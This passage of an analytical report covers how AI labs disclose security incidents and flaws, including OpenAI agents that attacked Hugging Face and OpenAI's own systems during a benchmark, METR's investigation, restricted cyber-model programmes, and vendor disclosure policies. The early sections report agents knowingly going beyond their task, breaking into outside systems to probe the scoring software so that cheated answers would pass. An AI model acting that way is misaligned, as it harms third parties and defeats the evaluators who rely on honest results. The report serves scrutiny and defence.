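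One of those bullet points shows how an accurate early statement can mislead. OpenAI wrote that no model planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. A month later it disclosed that agents running another research model, from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, had gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The earlier statement was true, because it covered only Hugging Face and this model was not Astra itself. But a reader in July could reasonably have thought that OpenAI's next generation of models had no part in the affair. OpenAI corrected that impression eight days before it released Astra.

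### What METR's investigation added

OpenAI asked the research organisation METR to examine the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt had earlier posted a list of 13 matters to explore. The team had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

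METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway.

The team also corrected OpenAI's explanation of why the agents attacked. In July OpenAI had written that the models were "hyperfocused" on finding solutions to the test and had taken them from Hugging Face's database. METR found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring software worked, because they wrongly believed that it would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. Hiding the answer keys better would not have removed this motive. OpenAI's August summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), also acknowledges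 that many agents kept attacking after they had the answers.

METR's independence had limits. It took no payment but accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for its analysis. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR said that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. METR also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

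The limits on the subject matter were more serious. METR focused on 7 to 13 July. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's internal investigation, its planned remedies and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. Readers therefore have an outside account of what the agents did, but only OpenAI's account of why its staff missed the early signs.

### What an incident report should contain

According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a full investigation should establish, among other things, which models took part, which safeguards were active, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months and suggests that narrower investigations could supply the basic facts sooner. Before a full explanation is ready, victims and other defenders need to know when the attack happened, whom it affected, how much the model did alone, and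 what traces to look for.

OpenAI told Hugging Face about the attack on the day it linked it to its own agents, and told the public a day later, whereas Anthropic took about two months to publish. Anthropic's delay was partly excusable because it was investigating a foreign intelligence operation and had already contacted victims. OpenAI's speed is less impressive given that it took nine days to notice that its agents were inside another company, and it conceded that "some early signals" could have prompted an earlier response. If disclosure time is counted only from when a lab recognises an attack, a lab with poor monitoring gets more time. A report should therefore give the date of the first missed warning as well as the date of discovery, as OpenAI's August report does.

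**Affected parties.** A lab should tell every victim directly, but it need not name them all in public. A named victim may attract other attackers, and victims who expect publicity may be less willing to cooperate. Anthropic's list of industries was probably enough for the public, though it could have given an exact number instead of "a handful" with no downside. OpenAI named JFrog and the cloud company Modal, one of whose customers the agents had attacked, but referred to another service only as "Organization 1". OpenAI said that the agents had used one customer's account at that service and that it had found no wider damage, which is what the service's other customers most need to know.

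**Extent of autonomy.** Anthropic's estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the work is hard to interpret. The company based it on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but did not explain whether it was counting time, tasks or something else. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. Klein told CyberScoop that people had also built the software that directed Claude, which was the hardest part, and it is unclear whether the percentage includes that work. Anthropic's summary post gave a more concrete estimate of four to six critical human decisions per campaign. Anthropic also corrected a claim in the post that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. The true rate was often "multiple per second".

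OpenAI's case is clearer, because no person directed the attack. However, Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not disclose the prompt it gave the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that labs can adapt. OpenAI could at least have said whether it adapted them, since readers can't otherwise judge how hard the instructions pushed the agents to succeed at any cost.

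Hugging Face did best at giving defenders traces they could use. Elastic, a security software company, matched each stage of the published timeline to rules that detect similar behaviour. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* drew on more than 500 items that the agents had left in public places. Hugging Face could be specific because it had already closed the flaws the agents used to get in. OpenAI at first withheld the name of JFrog's product. By the time it gave the name, JFrog had issued a new version, and the release notes credited OpenAI with finding eight flaws (Willison, 2026).

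The traces an attack leaves are most useful to defenders while the attacker is still active. OpenAI had stopped its agents and held their records, so it could look for other victims itself, and defenders had little use for a list of addresses the agents would never use again. The group in Anthropic's 2025 report had lost its Claude accounts but could continue with other tools. Published traces would have been more useful in that case, but Anthropic, unlike OpenAI, withheld them.

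Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a clear public deadline for telling victims. On its *Threat Intelligence* page, Anthropic promises to share findings "when relevant". OpenAI's new response plan is meant to settle who decides about notifying affected parties "where appropriate". The plan sets a goal of alerting OpenAI's own staff to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes, but no time limit for telling the affected company.

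## Telling selected partners first

In 2025, Anthropic shared its indicators of compromise privately instead of publishing them or keeping them secret. Labs do something similar with models that are good at hacking, through *restricted access programmes* that give vetted organisations a model, or abilities of a model, that the public does not get. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives the usual reason, that hacking skills are dual-use. Anthropic therefore blocks most security work on the models it sells to everyone, and lifts some of the blocks for customers it has checked.

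Members of such a programme may receive the model, the findings, or permission to pass the findings on. Suppose two banks run the same payment software. If a lab gives one bank the model, it can search all its software for flaws. If the lab only tells that bank about a flaw in the payment software, the bank can protect itself against that one flaw. In both cases, the other bank benefits only if the first is allowed to warn it. The risks also differ, because a lab can cut off a member's access to a model that runs on the lab's own computers but can't make people forget a flaw they have read about.

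### Project Glasswing and its original terms

Anthropic's Project Glasswing began in April 2026 with about 50 members, which could use Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Quartz described them as large companies and organisations that manage critical digital infrastructure. The named partners included Apple, Cisco, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the bank JPMorgan. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model.

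The original terms gave members the model but required them to keep their findings inside the programme. According to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*, members reported their findings to Anthropic but not to the wider community of defenders. Anthropic said the members themselves had asked for confidentiality because they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about attackers targeting them if their membership became known.

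These are good reasons to keep quiet about an unpatched flaw, but weaker reasons to keep quiet about everything a member learned, such as how to sort real flaws from false alarms. The terms also made Anthropic responsible for warning anyone outside the programme, although a member that finds a flaw in shared software may know better than Anthropic who else depends on that software.

### The new terms of May 2026

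In May, Anthropic changed the terms to let members reveal that they belong to Glasswing and decide for themselves whether to share findings, tools, code and advice. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* lists the permitted recipients as security teams at other companies, government agencies, industry bodies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. Members must still follow responsible disclosure norms, which The Next Web explained means allowing reasonable time for a patch and limiting details that an attacker could use.

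The change followed criticism that the original terms left smaller organisations exposed. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic US congressman who co-chairs a commission on AI, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. He also urged Anthropic's competitors, including OpenAI, to take a similar approach. The letter probably did not cause the revision, because Anthropic had begun sending members the new terms the week before. But The Next Web reported that financial regulators had also argued privately against keeping findings inside a programme that excluded most of them.

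A company with access can share useful findings without exposing a flaw, as the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare did that week. It reported that Mythos Preview could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack, which other leading models had failed to do. It also warned that the model raised many false alarms, especially in software written in the programming languages C and C++. Its advice, which any company can follow and which tells attackers little, was to add layers of defence that limit how far an intruder can get, rather than rely only on faster patching.

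The new terms permit members to warn others but do not require it. A member may still stay silent to avoid embarrassment, or because its lawyers see a risk only in speaking. The Next Web also noted that the revision did not resolve the objection that members saw the findings first and everyone else depended on what they chose to share.

### Who can get access now

Anthropic enlarged Glasswing in June. CyberScoop's *Anthropic expanding access to Project Glasswing* reported that about 150 organisations in 15 countries would join, and Tolomia's (2026) *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* put the new total at roughly 200. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company was not yet selling the model to everyone because a general release would need safeguards strong enough to stop misuse and precise enough to allow legitimate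 work. Anthropic believed that no developer had such safeguards.

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its older Cyber Verification Program, which had given vetted security teams access to other Claude models with fewer blocks. The combined programme has three tiers. OpenAI had divided its programme, Daybreak, into two tiers in August.

| Tier | Who can join | What the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
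| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders, including some individual researchers | General models with safeguards adapted to defensive work, such as reviewing code and checking patches |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Approved customers doing authorised security testing | Models trained specially for hacking tasks |
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Work such as analysing malware, responding to attacks and confirming flaws |
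| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations only, with up to 75 users | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations only, with up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids and flight systems |

OpenAI recommends Blue to most defenders. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* reported that the specialised model in Red completed 95% of advanced hacking requests in OpenAI's tests, far more than the standard GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI balances this capability with identity checks and monitoring. On 5 November, it launched the stronger GPT-6 Cyber to a few Red customers and planned to extend it to the rest within weeks. By default, these customers can use the model through OpenAI's programming interface only from approved networks.

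An approved customer could also cause harm by accident if the model attacks something outside the agreed targets, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model built to keep vulnerability research* (Riley, 2026) describes a test that surrounds a difficult task with forbidden targets that are easy to break into. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked those targets in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI observed no violations when it included the instructions. The improvement is large, but customers will use the model in situations the test did not include.

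Anthropic's checks become stricter with each tier. *Cyber Verification Program*, a help page the company keeps up to date, sets a target of two days for Defense applications. Individuals may have to show a passport or similar document and take a live photo of themselves. A company applying for Red Team Access must provide evidence such as a testing accreditation or a recent CVE credit. For Specialized Access, Anthropic reviews every organisation together with the US government and sets no target date. All three tiers include the Mythos models, so by December an individual researcher with a paid account could apply to use a successor to the model that Anthropic had limited to about 50 organisations in April.

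The earliest members still have an advantage. Anthropic is moving Glasswing's members into the Specialized tier without asking them to reapply for the current models. A new applicant for that tier must show that it is authorised to test critical systems and explain what it can't do in the Red Team tier.

By default, Anthropic's members may use the models only on their own organisation's software and systems, or for independent research if they report the findings to the software's maintainer. A security firm needs separate approval to use the models for clients. If it runs a managed service, its clients receive finished reports or patches but never use the model or see its raw output, so Anthropic can share the findings more widely than the model.

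### Working with Mozilla on Firefox

A lab can also look for flaws in someone else's software and work directly with the maintainer. Anthropic did this with Mozilla in early 2026. It wanted a harder test for Claude Opus 4.6 and first had the model try to reproduce old, published Firefox flaws. The model reproduced many of them, but some might have been in its training data, so the researchers asked it to look for new flaws in the current version.

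In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model reported its first flaw after 20 minutes. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed it and sent Mozilla a report with a proposed patch. By the time they had finished, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. A Mozilla researcher then contacted them and, after some discussion, encouraged them to send everything in bulk without checking each crash first.

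Maintainers usually complain about unchecked reports, but Mozilla asked Anthropic for them. Mozilla knew its own code and could quickly judge which crashes mattered. It also told Anthropic which kinds of finding were worth reporting. Its engineers said that minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations of the flaws and suggested patches helped them trust the reports. A small project without a security team might still prefer fewer reports that someone else has checked.

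Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, including 22 vulnerabilities that the model had found in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of these as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in all of 2025. By the time Anthropic published its account on 6 March, Mozilla had fixed most of the reported problems in Firefox 148 and planned to fix the others in later versions. Publishing before those were fixed added little risk, since people already assume that a browser has unfixed bugs.

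Anthropic later reused some of these flaws to test Mythos Preview. All of them had been patched by then, so the lab could describe the test in detail without exposing anyone who had updated the browser.

Mozilla continued to work with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Gülen (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches Daybreak to rival Anthropic in AI cybersecurity race* that Mythos Preview had helped Mozilla find and patch 271 vulnerabilities by April. In November OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 flaws in Firefox. Riley wrote that Mozilla had released fixes for many of these, so OpenAI published the total before every fix was ready.

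### The 948 Linux flaws

OpenAI published much further ahead of the fixes with Linux. On 4 November, the day before it launched GPT-6 Cyber, it released *A thousand fewer paths to root*. "Root" is the administrator's account on a Linux computer, and each flaw the report describes lets someone who already has limited access to a computer take full control of it.

OpenAI had run the model in October as part of an automated system that looks for flaws, tests them, writes exploits and proposes patches. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026), the system began with 2,308 possible flaws, reproduced 1,724 of them and wrote 1,169 working exploits. After removing variants, OpenAI counted 948 distinct flaws. The tests used a standard version of Linux with its normal protections on. Kovacs's *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*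 (2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per flaw.

Few of the 948 had been fixed when OpenAI published. At the end of the ten-day run and analysis, the Linux kernel already contained fixes for 61, or about 6%. Developers were preparing patches for another 43, and 299 were under public discussion. These figures include work the Linux developers did independently of OpenAI's reports.

OpenAI's system wrote a proposed patch for each Linux kernel flaw it found, but a proposed patch protects nobody until the maintainers accept it and users install it. The title of Fadilpašić's article, *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (2026), therefore makes the repairs sound more complete than they were. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) quotes an Axios report that human researchers reviewed the findings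 before sending them to maintainers. By the time it published, OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports, starting with the most serious flaws, and was working through the others with partners.

OpenAI withheld the most dangerous details. In a sample of 166 exploits, it identified at least ten techniques that were new even to the outside experts it consulted, and it did not explain how they worked. The published total gives attackers little help in finding a particular flaw, because the kernel has about 40 million lines of code. The 299 flaws under public discussion are a greater concern. Attackers could already read those discussions, but they can now learn from OpenAI's report that a model has turned hundreds of such flaws into working attacks. This is a good example of what Bostrom called an attention hazard.

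Defenders do not seem to have needed the total on 4 November rather than a few months later. The report gives them a reason to limit who can log in to their Linux computers and to expect many urgent updates, but OpenAI could have given that advice without the number of exploits or the price of each. The timing suggests that OpenAI chose the date to suit the launch of its model. Since OpenAI withheld the details of unpatched flaws, the early publication probably did little harm.

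### The case for a head start

OpenAI says Daybreak is meant to equip trusted defenders "before attackers deploy offensive AI capabilities at scale". Anthropic makes the same case for Glasswing. The argument assumes that attackers do not yet have a similar model but soon will, that the chosen members can protect many people besides themselves, that they can fix flaws faster than attackers catch up, and that neither the model nor the findings will leak.

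In April, it was reasonable to assume that attackers did not yet have a model comparable to Mythos Preview. If they had, restricting access to it would only have handicapped defenders. As the comparison of open-weight models showed, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview within about five months. That is enough time for defenders to benefit from a head start, but only if they act quickly.

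#### Whom the members protect

Favouring large companies makes sense if their products reach the most people. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw in its operating system, everyone who installs the update benefits. A bank mainly protects itself and its customers, so permission to share findings matters most for Glasswing members that use software but do not make it. Quartz reported in May that US banks with access to Mythos Preview were passing findings to community and regional banks that did not have it.

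The argument is weaker for the independent open-source maintainers O'Shei wrote about, whose code large companies rely on. The labs have tried to help them. In June, OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits started a programme that, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), combines AI research with expert review to help maintainers fix flaws as well as find them. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for open-source security. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering open-source projects free, regular scans by its strongest models.

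Free scans give maintainers the findings without requiring any skill with the model. But most of this help arrived months after the large companies received Mythos Preview, and credits for using a model do not pay maintainers to review the patches it writes.

Foreign governments are in a more difficult position. In May the Pentagon was using Mythos Preview to find and patch flaws across US government systems, while several foreign authorities were following what the model found in banks. Anthropic was also preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, at the request of the Bank of England's governor. A briefing can warn a government about flaws that Anthropic and its members know of, but it does not let the government use the model to search its own software.

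The June expansion included organisations overseas, and a foreign power company can now apply for Defense Access, which Anthropic says suits most operators of critical infrastructure. The US government still takes part in approving new members of the most powerful tier. The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also lists reasons for refusing an applicant, including the laws of the country it operates in, the risk that someone could compel it to hand over access, and a mainly military, intelligence or law enforcement customer base. These are sensible precautions against misuse, but they also mean that an American company, in consultation with the American government, decides which other countries' defenders get the strongest tools. A government with poor relations with the United States would have good reason to build or buy its own.

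#### Whether members can fix flaws in time

*Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reported that Glasswing members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total had so far been rated high or critical.

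Anthropic thinks the true total is at least five times higher, because the figure comes from a survey of only some members. That estimate is uncertain, since the members that answered may have been the most active. The survey figures also don't show how many of the flaws found were fixed, which is what the head start depends on.

The evidence on fixing flaws is much less encouraging. Anthropic acknowledged in October that Glasswing had not yet achieved "a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". Experts quoted in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* considered repair the bottleneck. In September, Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release as AI bug hunters* reported that Linux maintainers felt "completely overwhelmed". Weeks later, OpenAI's October run added hundreds more flaws to their work.

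Mozilla shows that a head start can work when the maintainer has paid engineers and can send updates to hundreds of millions of users. Linux is a harder case because, after its maintainers accept a fix, the organisations that package Linux still have to include it in their own versions, and computer owners have to install it. A lab that wants its head start to reduce risk should therefore favour members that can fix software over those that can only look for flaws, and should pay for repairs as well as searches.

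#### Leaks and the end of the lead

Each new member adds accounts that a criminal could steal. The labs reduce this risk with seat limits, short-lived keys and approved networks, and Anthropic normally keeps records of members' activity to look for misuse. If someone steals an account, the lab can close it, but the thief keeps any exploit already written.

A leaked finding is harder to contain, and the May terms increased the number of people who might leak one. Each member now judges for itself how much detail is safe to share, so one careless member could reveal an unpatched flaw in a product that many others use. The new terms are still better than the old ones, because a member can often warn others by naming the product and a temporary precaution without describing the flaw.

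The lead also ends even if nothing leaks, because rivals build their own models. Once attackers can download a comparable model, withholding the original gives little protection and leaves ordinary defenders worse equipped. Anthropic opened its Mythos models to individual applicants in October, after Z.ai released GLM-5.3 for anyone to download.

A lab can search again with a stronger model, as both companies have done, while maintainers may still be working through the flaws the last one found. In July, OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and exploit 166 Linux flaws. In October, the company found 948, even though Linux developers had spent three months fixing flaws and strengthening the kernel. If this continues, each new model will give its chosen users another lead over attackers, but the list of flaws waiting for a fix will grow.

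## The rules labs follow when they report flaws in other people's software

By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects. OpenAI had sent hundreds of reports to the developers of Linux alone. Both companies have published policies on how they report a flaw and when they may make it public. Google's Project Zero team, which has searched widely used products for flaws since 2014, has an older policy. Many others who find flaws adopted its 90-day deadline.

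### From discovery to publication

Suppose a lab's model finds a flaw in a small library that many photo apps use to open image files. The lab first validates the finding by checking that the flaw is real and that an attacker could use it. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) requires a security engineer to review anything an automated system finds before OpenAI reports it. If an engineer found the flaw, a second engineer reviews the report.

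The lab then reports the flaw privately to the maintainer. OpenAI's reports usually explain what an attacker could do, list the affected versions, and show how to reproduce the flaw. OpenAI prefers to email the vendor's security team or use the private reporting channel on GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects. It avoids public bug trackers, where attackers could read the report. A finder that sets a deadline states it in this first report. Project Zero (2019) used a standard sentence telling the vendor that it had 90 days.

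OpenAI also checks whether it uses the affected software itself, so it can protect its own systems while other users wait for a fix. Most companies would do the same, but this gives whoever finds a flaw an advantage over other users.

The maintainer is supposed to acknowledge the report. By 2 November, maintainers had responded to about 71% of Anthropic's reports (3,635). Anthropic says open-source maintainers are receiving more reports than they used to.

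Next, the maintainer writes a fix and releases a new version. In the example, this repairs the library, but the photo apps still have the flaw until their makers include the new version in an update and users install it. Tim Willis of Project Zero calls the app makers' delay the "upstream patch gap", because the library is upstream of the apps that depend on it.

The maintainer usually also publishes an *advisory*, a short notice listing the vulnerable versions and advising users to update. Anthropic lets maintainers decide whether to publish one, and some have released a fix without an advisory. Users may then not realise that the update is urgent. The full technical details normally come last, including how the flaw works and possibly code that demonstrates it.

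Several general standards describe this process. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147 covers how vendors should receive reports and publish advisories. The CERT Coordination Center publishes a guide for everyone involved. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, has guidelines for flaws that affect several vendors at once. All of these are voluntary, and labs still have to choose their own deadlines. In its policy, Anthropic promises to follow "industry vulnerability disclosure norms" but doesn't name any.

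### Three policies compared

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets new time limits for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. OpenAI's policy dates from September 2025. Silvanovich (2026) announced Project Zero's current rules in *Policy and Disclosure* on 13 November.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Open-source software, and closed-source software that Anthropic has permission to test | Open-source and commercial software, including products OpenAI uses | Flaws of substantial severity with a demonstrated effect on security |
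| Deadline | 30 days for high and critical flaws, 45 for others | None | 90 days, falling to 60 on 2 February 2027 and 30 on 3 January 2028 |
| Extensions | 14 days on request if the maintainer is making progress, and longer for unusually difficult repairs | Not needed | None, apart from rare exceptions |
| Attackers already using the flaw | Target of 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without consent, on no set date | 7 days |
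| Silent maintainer | Aims to involve an outside coordinator after 15 days, and publishes at the deadline | May publish, or inform a coordinator or government agency | Publishes at the deadline |
| Dispute over severity | Usually accepts the maintainer's rating | May publish if the disagreement is serious | Severity does not affect the date |
| Full detail after a fix | Usually 30 days after the patch | No set wait, and usually only with consent | On the original date |

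OpenAI's policy is the least specific. It states, "We do not commit to strict publication timelines", and OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainer's explicit consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, it can't reach the maintainer, the maintainer has not acted with "appropriate diligence", or publication is essential to protect OpenAI's own property. These grounds are broad enough that a vendor can't block publication forever. But OpenAI decides when one of them applies, and outsiders have no deadline to hold it to. Schneier complained that in CERT's early years vendors had no deadline and so no reason to hurry, and the same complaint applies here. Without deadlines, though, volunteers with a long list of reports can fix the worst flaws first.

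OpenAI's handling of the flaw in JFrog's Artifactory shows how much freedom its disclosure policy gives it. OpenAI's agents had exploited the flaw, so the company arguably had grounds to publish immediately. Instead, it waited 22 days after telling JFrog before publicly naming the product. Anthropic's target would have been seven days. Waiting was defensible because the only known attackers were OpenAI's own agents, and an early announcement could have attracted others.

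Project Zero has moved in the opposite direction. Under its older *90+30 policy*, a vendor that released a patch within 90 days got another 30 days before the details became public. A vendor that had nearly finished a patch could ask for a 14-day grace period. The new policy, which Silvanovich calls "Full X", drops both. Project Zero publishes the details a fixed number of days after its report, whether or not the vendor has released a patch. It makes exceptions if attackers are already using the flaw, if someone else has published the details, or if the vendor asks for earlier publication.

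Project Zero changed the rule partly to save work. Its staff often had to contact a vendor several times about a single report to agree on whether the flaw was fixed, which is harder to settle when the vendor temporarily switches off the faulty feature instead of repairing it. With the help of AI, the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and Silvanovich wrote that such negotiations were becoming unmanageable. A fixed date needs no negotiation, so both the team and the vendor can use software to manage it. Project Zero will still track whether vendors have fixed the flaws it reports and tell them if they have not, but whether a flaw is fixed will no longer affect the date.

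When the date is fixed, a vendor that needs two more days can't get them. Anthropic's policy is more flexible. Besides the 14-day extension, it allows longer for flaws in critical infrastructure or in technical standards that many products follow. If the same mistake appears in many projects, Anthropic aims to give all the maintainers what they need to respond before it publishes. Project Zero rarely makes exceptions. It did for Spectre and Meltdown, which were flaws in computer processors, and says it will consider doing so again.

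#### Who decides how serious a flaw is

Project Zero ignores severity when it sets a deadline because, as Silvanovich argues, attackers are no more likely to notice a severe flaw than a mild one. But a severe flaw puts users in more danger because it can do more harm, so there is more reason to hurry. Anthropic's shorter deadline for high and critical flaws reflects this.

Anthropic's approach requires agreement on which flaws are severe. If a maintainer rates a flaw lower than Anthropic does, Anthropic will usually accept the maintainer's rating. For example, wolfSSL's maintainers gave a low rating to a flaw that Claude had rated high. Under the new policy, a disagreement like that would normally extend the deadline from 30 days to 45. Accepting maintainers' ratings is reasonable because they often understand their software better than the finder does, but it also lets them influence their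 own deadline. Anthropic makes an exception if it has credible evidence that attackers are using the flaw.

#### How binding the policies are

None of the companies gives maintainers a firm guarantee. Anthropic's policy often qualifies its commitments with words such as "aim", "generally" and "may". OpenAI says that its policy is not a contract, that nobody should rely on it, and that the company may depart from it. Project Zero commits most firmly to a date, but it still reserves the right to make exceptions.

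Anthropic has already missed some of its own deadlines. In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (16 November 2026), it acknowledged that it had not yet published some high- and critical-severity flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. The delay probably spared some users from attack, but maintainers may now expect more time when a new deadline passes.

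### A flaw reported on 1 March 2027

Suppose a finder reports a high-severity flaw in the image library on 1 March 2027. The table shows when the public would learn the details under the policies of Anthropic, Project Zero and OpenAI.

| What happens | Anthropic | Project Zero | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maintainer releases a fix on day 20 (21 March) | Full detail around day 50 (20 April) | Day 60 (30 April) | No set date, usually with consent |
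| The maintainer never fixes it | Day 30 (31 March), or day 44 (14 April) with an extension | Day 60 (30 April) | No set date |
| Attackers are already using it | Target of day 7 (8 March), or day 14 (15 March) with an extension | Target of day 7 (8 March) | No set date, but evidence of attacks allows publication without consent |

In the first case, Anthropic can publish in two stages. Its policy allows it to share details once a patch is out, but it generally waits another 30 days before giving "full technical details", so that people have time to install the patch. The policy doesn't define how these differ from the details Anthropic can share earlier. For example, a brief notice on 21 March might name the library and the kind of flaw, and the full explanation might follow on 20 April. Under the previous policy's 45-day wait, it would have come on 5 May.

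Project Zero gives users 40 days to install this fix because the maintainer finished it on day 20 of a 60-day deadline. A fix on day 55 would have left them five days. From January 2028, when the deadline falls to 30 days, a fix on day 20 will leave them ten. Silvanovich accepts giving users less time because attackers with AI models can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, which makes further secrecy less useful.

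If the maintainer never fixes the flaw, Anthropic publishes it 20 days earlier than it would have published the full details after a fix. This rewards maintainers who finish in time. But if they don't, users are left with a published flaw and no patch, even though they can't make a maintainer work faster. Anthropic grants the 14-day extension only if the maintainer is cooperating and making progress. If the maintainer had not answered by 16 March, Anthropic would instead aim to pass the report to an outside coordinator, which might know another way to reach the project.

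If attackers are already using a flaw, keeping it secret mainly hides the details from people who could defend themselves. Even without a patch, a photo app's developers could stop the app from opening the affected type of image if they knew about the problem. For such flaws, Anthropic aims for a patch or a temporary measure like this within seven days, and may allow another seven if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for more time.

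During the change of policy, the deadline also depends on when Anthropic reports the flaw. If it reports a high-severity flaw on 31 December 2026, the old 90-day deadline falls on 31 March 2027. If it reports a similar flaw a day later, the deadline under the new policy is 31 January. A maintainer who received both reports would have to fix the second flaw two months before the first.

### Early notice that a flaw exists

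The Project Zero dates in the example are for technical details. The public could learn that the flaw existed by about 8 March. Under a trial that began in July 2025, Project Zero publishes the vendor or project, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw. The list in Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, updated on 3 November 2026, includes flaws in two groups of Apple software, "macOS Frameworks" and "Image Frameworks". Project Zero reported them on 30 October, with a deadline of 28 January.

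Willis explained that the notices were mainly for companies that build their products on other companies' software. A phone maker that sees a notice about a chip in its phones can ask the chip maker about the fix and prepare to include it. The dates also let outsiders measure how long a fix takes to reach people's devices. Big Sleep, an AI system that Project Zero developed with Google DeepMind to find flaws, joined the trial.

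Such a notice could also tell attackers where to look. Willis replied that Project Zero would not release technical details or other information that it believed would materially help someone find the flaw. He acknowledged that the notices would bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose software no other company builds on, but said these vendors received only a minority of the team's reports. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had "mixed feelings" about the change.

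Willis's reply has become less convincing since 2025 because AI models have sped up the search for flaws. The risk is probably still small for Apple's software, which attackers examine anyway, but it would be much greater for an obscure open-source library.

Anthropic doesn't name the product in its public ledger until the disclosure window closes, so a phone maker can't use the ledger to prepare for a fix. Since Anthropic reports flaws to hundreds of open-source projects, many much smaller than Apple, withholding the names is safer.

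### Labels, patches and pace

A model can find enough flaws to overwhelm a maintainer, which a person working by hand rarely does. Its mistakes can also be hard to spot because it describes false findings as fluently as real ones. Anthropic's policy therefore includes several commitments that older disclosure policies did not need.

Anthropic labels reports that originated with AI, so maintainers know to watch for a model's typical errors, such as exaggerating a flaw's severity. OpenAI credits the flaws it reports to "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark", after its AI security agent, and may also name particular people, systems or agents. But its policy also covers flaws that people find, so the standard credit doesn't show whether a model or a person found the flaw. Labels with only "AI", or only "Claude" as in FreeBSD's advisories, are also of little use for comparing models.

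Anthropic also includes a proposed patch when it has the source code and its tools can produce one. It labels the patch's origin and offers to help the maintainer improve it. The maintainer still has to check that the patch fixes the flaw without breaking anything else. OpenAI doesn't promise patches in its policy, although its system wrote them for the Linux flaws.

Before sending many findings to one project, Anthropic tries to agree with the maintainers on a pace they can sustain, except for flaws that attackers are already using. OpenAI's policy has no similar commitment. It lists "high scale, low friction" among its principles, and OpenAI promises to send only validated, actionable reports. Accurate reports are easier to handle, but several hundred can still overwhelm a small team.

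Pacing also leaves unreported flaws without a deadline, because Anthropic's deadline begins only when it sends a report. Anthropic's policy is to tell maintainers "as soon as possible", with no limit in days. By 2 November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Claude's findings, and Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of them. Some of the others were probably duplicates, or real flaws that a maintainer was unlikely to repair. But Anthropic acknowledges that many of the flaws it has confirmed remain unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. It may therefore know about a flaw for months before the maintainer's 30 days to fix it begin.

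### Human review and OSS Scanner

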